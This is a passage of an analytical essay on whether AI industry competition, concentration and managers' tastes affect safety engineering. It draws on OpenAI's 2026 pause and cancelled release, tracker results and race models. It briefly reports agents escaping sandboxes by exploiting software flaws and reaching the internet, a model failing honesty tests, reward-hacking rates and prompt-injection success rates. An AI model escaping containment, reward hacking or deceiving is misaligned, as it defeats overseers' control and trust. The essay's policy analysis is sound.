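The delay came only weeks after the break-in, however, and the incident may have mattered more than the policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes it as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had made a related choice in April, when it released its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A developer gives up less by limiting a release than by abandoning it, and restricting a model to selected customers may give it some prestige. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that ordinary paying customers were due to get Astra within days of its launch.

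OpenAI says that it used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI then fixed the faults. A company that only wanted to appear cautious could have paused for 11 days without looking for faults.

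OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. The delay would have suited an executive who wanted to keep getting credit for the pause. But the agents had also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and OpenAI may have wanted to wait until a fix was available.

The rules that OpenAI adopted in August could do more for safety than a single pause. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Like a published code that requires a repair, these rules let an engineer act without having to win an argument first.

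By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting containment during research as one of the company's standard safeguards. The document states another commitment, so it cannot show whether managers still check the containment when no incident is in the news.

### Why cancel GPT-6.1 Astra?

The cancelled release looks at first like the strongest evidence of leaders putting safety above profit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model failed its safety and alignment tests, including those on honesty. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developer intends.

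But businesses do not want to buy a dishonest model either. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts needs to know that the agent will report its own mistakes, and a developer that sold the bank an unreliable agent could lose it as a customer for good. A car maker that finds faulty brakes before a launch will usually delay the launch, whatever its chief executive feels about safety. The decision was also easier because OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime.

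The sacrifice was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by the middle of November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's leaders could not have been certain in September that a replacement would be ready so soon, but they knew much better than outsiders how the work was going. A cancellation with no replacement in sight would have been much stronger evidence that they were willing to lose money.

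The decision weighs against a simple version of the quiet-life hypothesis, in which managers let a launch go ahead because stopping it is unpleasant. Somebody at OpenAI read the results and acted on them. But the decision came during the September pause, when colleagues were already used to work stopping, so discussing it was probably easier than it would have been in June.

### Promises and measured behaviour

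Outsiders have recently begun to test the finished models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 tests that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of the tests checks for reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The table shows some of the results beside the developers' grades in the AI Safety Index.

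| Developer | Index grade, July 2026 | Model tested in December | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the same grade and very different results. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is not its most advanced model. Google also came first on another test, of how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. They succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in only 2.3 per cent of cases. A developer can evidently be good at one kind of safety engineering and bad at another, and a single grade for its policies and conduct does not show which kinds it is good at.

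GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate fits the idea that OpenAI did real repair work after cancelling its predecessor, but doesn't prove it, because the published results do not include a score for GPT-6.1 Astra. The profit explanation also fits. Customers can see when a model cheats on a task they have paid for, and they suffer directly when an attacker takes control of it, so a developer has commercial reasons to fix both problems. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. That kind of misuse would mostly harm people who are not the developer's customers.

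In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a similar public score for how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes such comparisons will start a "race to the top". They may well improve whatever they measure, because a chief executive can enjoy a good public score just as she enjoys a well-received policy. For her, the engineering behind the score becomes less of a duty and more of an amenity. But she gets no credit for isolating a test server from scores that cover only finished models, and the engineers who do that work may be reassigned to improving the score.

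### What leaders ask governments to do

Executives' political activity is another clue to their tastes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay in late 2026 on slowing the most advanced AI development. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, the essay listed five things that AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. A leader who wanted to do more safety work than competition allowed would ask for rules that also bound rivals, but so might one who expected the rules to be harder on smaller competitors.

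Hashim and Irwin name Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. They describe the fund as an attempt to discourage AI regulation. Brockman's donations do not necessarily reflect OpenAI's position, and he may believe that the proposed rules would do more harm than good.

The two men help to run similar companies in the same market, with models of about the same ability. If profit alone decided what AI executives wanted from governments, we would expect the two to want similar things. Their disagreement suggests that personal conviction matters at this level, as discretion theory assumes, and that it can favour speed as easily as caution. It is much less clear that either man's convictions affect whether anyone does routine work such as checking the test servers.

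## Would a more concentrated AI industry do more safety work?

No frontier developer has gone for long without serious rivals. OpenAI came closest during GPT-4's year in the lead, when AI models could do far less harm than they can now. People who expect developers to be more careful when there are fewer of them therefore rely mostly on economic models of a race. These models usually treat each developer as a single person who wants to win or maximize profit. They leave out managers who dislike reading test reports or enjoy announcing policies, so we have to add managerial slack ourselves.

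### Why a dominant developer might be more careful

A developer has more reason to skip a month of testing when a rival could use that month to overtake it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects competition with this trade-off between speed and safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave like those players, a developer that is far ahead has less reason to neglect safety.

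Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of the "safety tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe compared with building an equally capable one that may not be. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the developers' performance added together. A disaster at any developer cancels the prize and hurts everyone. If the prize is worth 1, each developer maximises

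(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × loss from it) − cost of computing power.

Suppose two developers have performance scores of 60 and 40, which gives the leader a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the leader moves some computing power to safety and its score falls by a sixth, to 50, its chance drops to about 56 per cent. A more dominant leader would lose much less. If the scores were 95 and 5, the same proportional cut would lower the leader's chance only from 95 to about 94 per cent. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer could bring the chance of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero.

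A small subsidy can have the opposite effect, because the other developer may cut corners to keep up. Jensen warns in a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that safety can be especially poor when one developer is only slightly ahead. Leads in today's industry typically last about seven weeks, so it looks more like that case than like dominance by one developer. Helping the more careful developer can also backfire unless the developers differ greatly, because its rival may respond by taking more risks, which the careful one may be unable to offset.

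Extra money does not guarantee more safety either. Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1, and it doubles its computing power while keeping the same split between safety and performance. Assume that performance grows with the square root of the computing power used for it, and that the odds at a given level of performance grow with the square root of the computing power used for safety. If each 1 per cent rise in performance alone lowers the odds by 2 per cent, the developer's overall odds fall to about 6.4 to 1. If it lowers them by only 0.5 per cent, the overall odds rise to about 10.7 to 1. In the first case, the developer has to give safety a growing share of its computing power to remain as safe as it was.

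Jensen and colleagues also point out that dominance guarantees safety only if performance has no value beyond helping a company win. A dominant company's leader who wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, such as a founder whose favourite amenity is speed, will keep spending on performance after her rivals have gone.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* still cited the model as a preprint in October 2026. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

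### How few developers would be few enough?

Other models vary the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms join the race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

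They also find a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda told her own school, UChicago Harris (2026), that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of money on risk also reverses at the critical number of firms. Richer firms always reach AGI sooner, but when there are few of them, they may also make it safer because they can afford both capabilities and safety work. In this model, it is therefore reasonable to hope that fewer, richer AI companies would be safer, as long as the industry has fewer firms than the critical number. That is hard to establish because the critical number depends on how much firms value winning and how bad they expect a catastrophe to be.

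Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a reason to doubt that reducing the industry to three developers would be enough. In this model, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule, set in their joint interest, on how much computing power to put into making AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative. The difference is still striking because an industry of three companies would already be concentrated.

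Even if only two AI developers remained, they might still race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of what is known about safety. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if their capabilities are only slightly ahead of that knowledge, but race if they are far ahead. A merger that left two evenly matched developers might therefore make them more careful only if it happened early, while their capabilities were only slightly ahead.

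Gan also describes a way to end the race without reducing the number of developers. If every company published its capability discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, because each company's research would advance every company's systems. Each would then bear all the danger that its research added, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication falls short of this because companies release their findings late and keep some secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

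### When competition makes products safer

The race models deal with disasters that harm everyone. Competition can work differently when an accident mainly harms the company whose product caused it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies an industry in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. For example, several travel agencies might use the same model for their customer-service chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses some of its reputation.

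The model has four steps. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI model, and this training benefits every agency. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee. Next, each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for, using data from its own business. Finally, the agencies compete for customers.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more trips, partly by taking customers from the others. Those customers add to its own profit but not to the industry's. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would be best for all of them together. Let *m* be the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, how similar their services are. A given cut in an agency's accident costs is worth more to that agency than to the industry by a factor of

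(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ).

With four agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each agency's chatbot gets about 41 per cent more effective safety data (√2 times as much) than the industry would choose. This assumes that the provider has not already done so much safety work that the agencies add nothing.

However, adding competitors does not always make the chatbots safer. Competition also reduces each agency's sales, so an accident costs each agency less. In the same example, each agency's safety level would be about 14 per cent higher with two agencies than with four. The level eventually rises again as the industry grows, because the provider can charge more customers for its own safety training and so does more of it. A cartel that set safety spending would therefore choose too little for its customers, but a smaller number of competing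 agencies might spend more on safety than a larger number would.

The provider may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $10 million and save the agencies $16 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of that saving, it receives only $8 million and will not do the work, although everyone could be better off if the agencies paid it a little more.

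Frontier developers are usually the providers in this arrangement, and Tsoy extends the model to several of them. As long as switching between providers is difficult, the number of providers doesn't affect safety investment. A second provider gives the agencies an alternative, which lowers the fees they pay, but each provider gains just as much from extra safety training as before. In this model, concentration among developers would therefore raise their profits without increasing safety investment.

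Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and studies less serious errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. This explains much of the difference from Jensen and colleagues' results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly expects fierce competition to encourage care about many kinds of accident, but argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophes. It cites, among other evidence, a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities. We expect a less competitive industry to have more time for those tests but perhaps less reason to fix problems such as rude replies.

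### Adding slack to the models

In the private-burden model, a manager who dislikes engineering has more money for it when competition weakens, but less reason to do it. Halving the pressure in the earlier example cut her engineering from 3.33 units to 2.5, and the cost of each unit would have to fall from 2 to 1 to return it to 3.33.

A fall that large is possible in AI because lost time is part of the cost. Suppose a unit of testing costs 0.6 in staff and computing power and 1.4 in damage from letting rivals catch up. If the rivals disappeared, the cost would fall to 0.6, and even the manager under less pressure would do about 3.8 units. If the two figures were swapped, she would do about 2.9 units, less than before the rivals left. The case for concentration is therefore strongest for safety work that mainly takes time, such as delaying a launch, and weaker for work that mainly takes a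 manager's attention, such as checking that the test servers are isolated.

A manager with fewer rivals can still face pressure from owners. If an alert board or a large shareholder can dismiss her, she may have the time and money for safety work without the freedom to neglect it. The import studies suggest that some relief from competition helps companies that are fighting to survive, but Giroud and Mueller's results point to a risk when managers have little to fear from either owners or competitors.

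If engineering is an amenity for only some leaders, the amount done depends on who leads. Suppose one possible leader in four enjoys it and the other three dislike it, with the same private burdens as before. Under stronger pressure from owners and competitors, a leader who enjoys engineering does 6.67 units and one who dislikes it does 3.33, for an average of 4.17. Under weaker pressure, they do 10 and 2.5, for an average of 4.38. The average is slightly higher under weaker pressure, but an industry with one dominant company then has a three-in-four chance of getting only 2.5 units.

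Those odds could change with each new leader. A leader who enjoys safety engineering may retire, die or lose her job, and her successor can cut the testing department without losing sales to a more careful competitor. Staff would also have fewer ways to object. The researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. If the industry had only one developer, he would have had to stay or leave frontier development.

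A company that came to dominate by moving quickly was probably run by somebody who liked moving quickly. Competition may therefore have favored the leaders least likely to use their new freedom for testing once their company dominates.

Fewer developers would still mean fewer places for a disaster to start. If four companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one next year, the total risk is about 3.9 per cent, so a single company with a 3 per cent chance would be safer than the four together, even though it took less care. This advantage would be smaller if that company took over its rivals' laboratories and ran as many risky experiments as they had.

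Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to relying on a few well-meaning companies because "good intentions are not a governance system." Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions openly, and proposes a publicly supported research centre with enough computing power for outside scientists to work on the most advanced AI. The centre would also help with the succession problem, because researchers outside the dominant company could notice if its testing got worse. But it would need access to dangerous systems and would have to protect them as carefully as the companies do.

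### Does the frontier have room for anyone but profit-maximisers?

Some critics of AI companies think the tastes of the companies' leaders hardly matter. They argue that frontier AI needs enormous investment, and that investors and suppliers of computing power will not pay for caution that loses money. A company that puts safety before profit will therefore fall behind, and only companies that act like profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier.

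Investors do have influence. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and he was chief executive again within days. But a company can need investors' money without having to maximise their profit. Suppose investors have put in $100 billion and want 10 per cent a year. If the company could earn $11 billion a year, its leaders can spend $1 billion of that on unprofitable projects and still give investors the return they want. The remaining $10 billion is Williamson's minimum profit. In a fiercely competitive market, companies can earn little more than this minimum, so the critics' claim is roughly right there.

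But leaders often can't tell what would maximise profit. Nobody can be sure whether a month of testing loses more in delayed sales than it saves by preventing accidents, so two leaders can choose differently while both sincerely tell investors that they are protecting the company's value. The political disagreement between Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president does not show that companies can keep spending on safety when it lowers profit, because political campaigning costs little compared with developing AI.

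Concentration would relax the constraint at first. If the company in the example lost its rivals and could earn $20 billion, its leaders would have $10 billion to spend as they liked. But buyers of its shares would soon notice the extra profit. If they still expected a 10 per cent return, they would pay $200 billion for the company and need the whole $20 billion in profit. The leaders would keep their freedom only if the new shareholders could not remove them, for example because a founder held most of the votes. So whether a richer industry did more safety work would depend heavily on its companies' voting rules as well as on the number of companies.

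Public ownership would avoid this problem. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious government-backed developer could improve outcomes in some circumstances, because its private competitors would become more careful too. But its managers would have no shareholders to answer to. They might use that freedom to do more testing, or they might be tempted to work less hard, as Hicks argued monopolists are.

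### Remedies for different kinds of neglect

A remedy that works on a hurried manager may have no effect on a comfortable one. The table shows each remedy's probable effect, depending on why safety engineering falls short.

| Remedy | If managers avoid engineering | If managers prefer other safety projects | If rivals leave no time for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of the engineering | Make neglect harder to hide | Show which projects reduce danger | Help if every rival must pass them |
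| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Take over some of the searching and arguing | Direct attention to faults | Help little unless they can delay work |
| Liability for accidents | Makes neglect more expensive | Makes useful work more attractive | Makes speed more expensive |
| Stronger duties for boards and executives | Add pressure to do unpleasant work | Discourage projects that do not pay | Help little |
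| Permission for rivals to cooperate | Could let them relax together | Could produce more joint pledges | Helps most |

If we don't know which theory is right, audits and liability are the most promising remedies, because both give managers more reason to do the engineering, whether they dislike it or would rather do something else. Audits work only if the auditors examine the engineering. The chemical industry's auditors checked management systems, and their certificates had no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

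The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan's model suggests that this omission matters, because raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, far less than the common rule on speed does. Audits would do more if they could delay a release instead of only producing a report.

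Auditors also need access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testers often miss faults, particularly when their access or resources are limited. It also reports that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Evaluators who work inside a company can see servers and failed tests that an annual auditor would miss, as the METR and Redwood review at OpenAI showed. But they can also become friendly with the people they should criticise, so it helps if somebody else pays them and they can publish their findings.

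Governments could also offer discounted computing power only to companies that pass an audit. Jensen's summary suggests that this would probably do much more for safety than simply raising or lowering the price for certain companies. The discount would reward profit-maximisers directly, and a manager who dislikes engineering would find it harder to explain to her board why the company had lost it.

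Liability would matter most where companies do not already pay for the harm they cause. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the agencies more to cover it. New liability can increase safety investment if most accidents are preventable. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and companies may invest less. Liability is also weaker against catastrophes, because a company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

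Stronger duties for boards and executives could help if managers do less safety engineering than owners want. Injuries fell after Delaware's supreme court exposed more executives to shareholder lawsuits, although the evidence on independent boards is contradictory. But even a perfectly obedient manager would do only as much safety work as suited the company and its shareholders, because the duties protect them.

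Cooperation between rivals could slow the race without a merger, but American competition law makes companies nervous about it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn some, such as price fixing, automatically. Courts weighing joint safety research would probably allow it. An agreement to pause development is legally riskier because it restricts output, which competition law exists partly to prevent.

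In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. The federal agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and as of March 2026 Felstead was still calling for new ones. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow safety pauses under a transparent process, with time limits and outside review.

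The review would matter because companies allowed to coordinate all their safety work might agree to do less of it. Tsoy's travel agencies invested more in safety as competitors than they would have chosen to together. Chief executives who all disliked engineering would find an agreement to do less especially attractive. An exemption could reduce this danger by letting companies agree on a minimum amount of testing but not a maximum, and by requiring them to show what they had tested and repaired before a pause ended.
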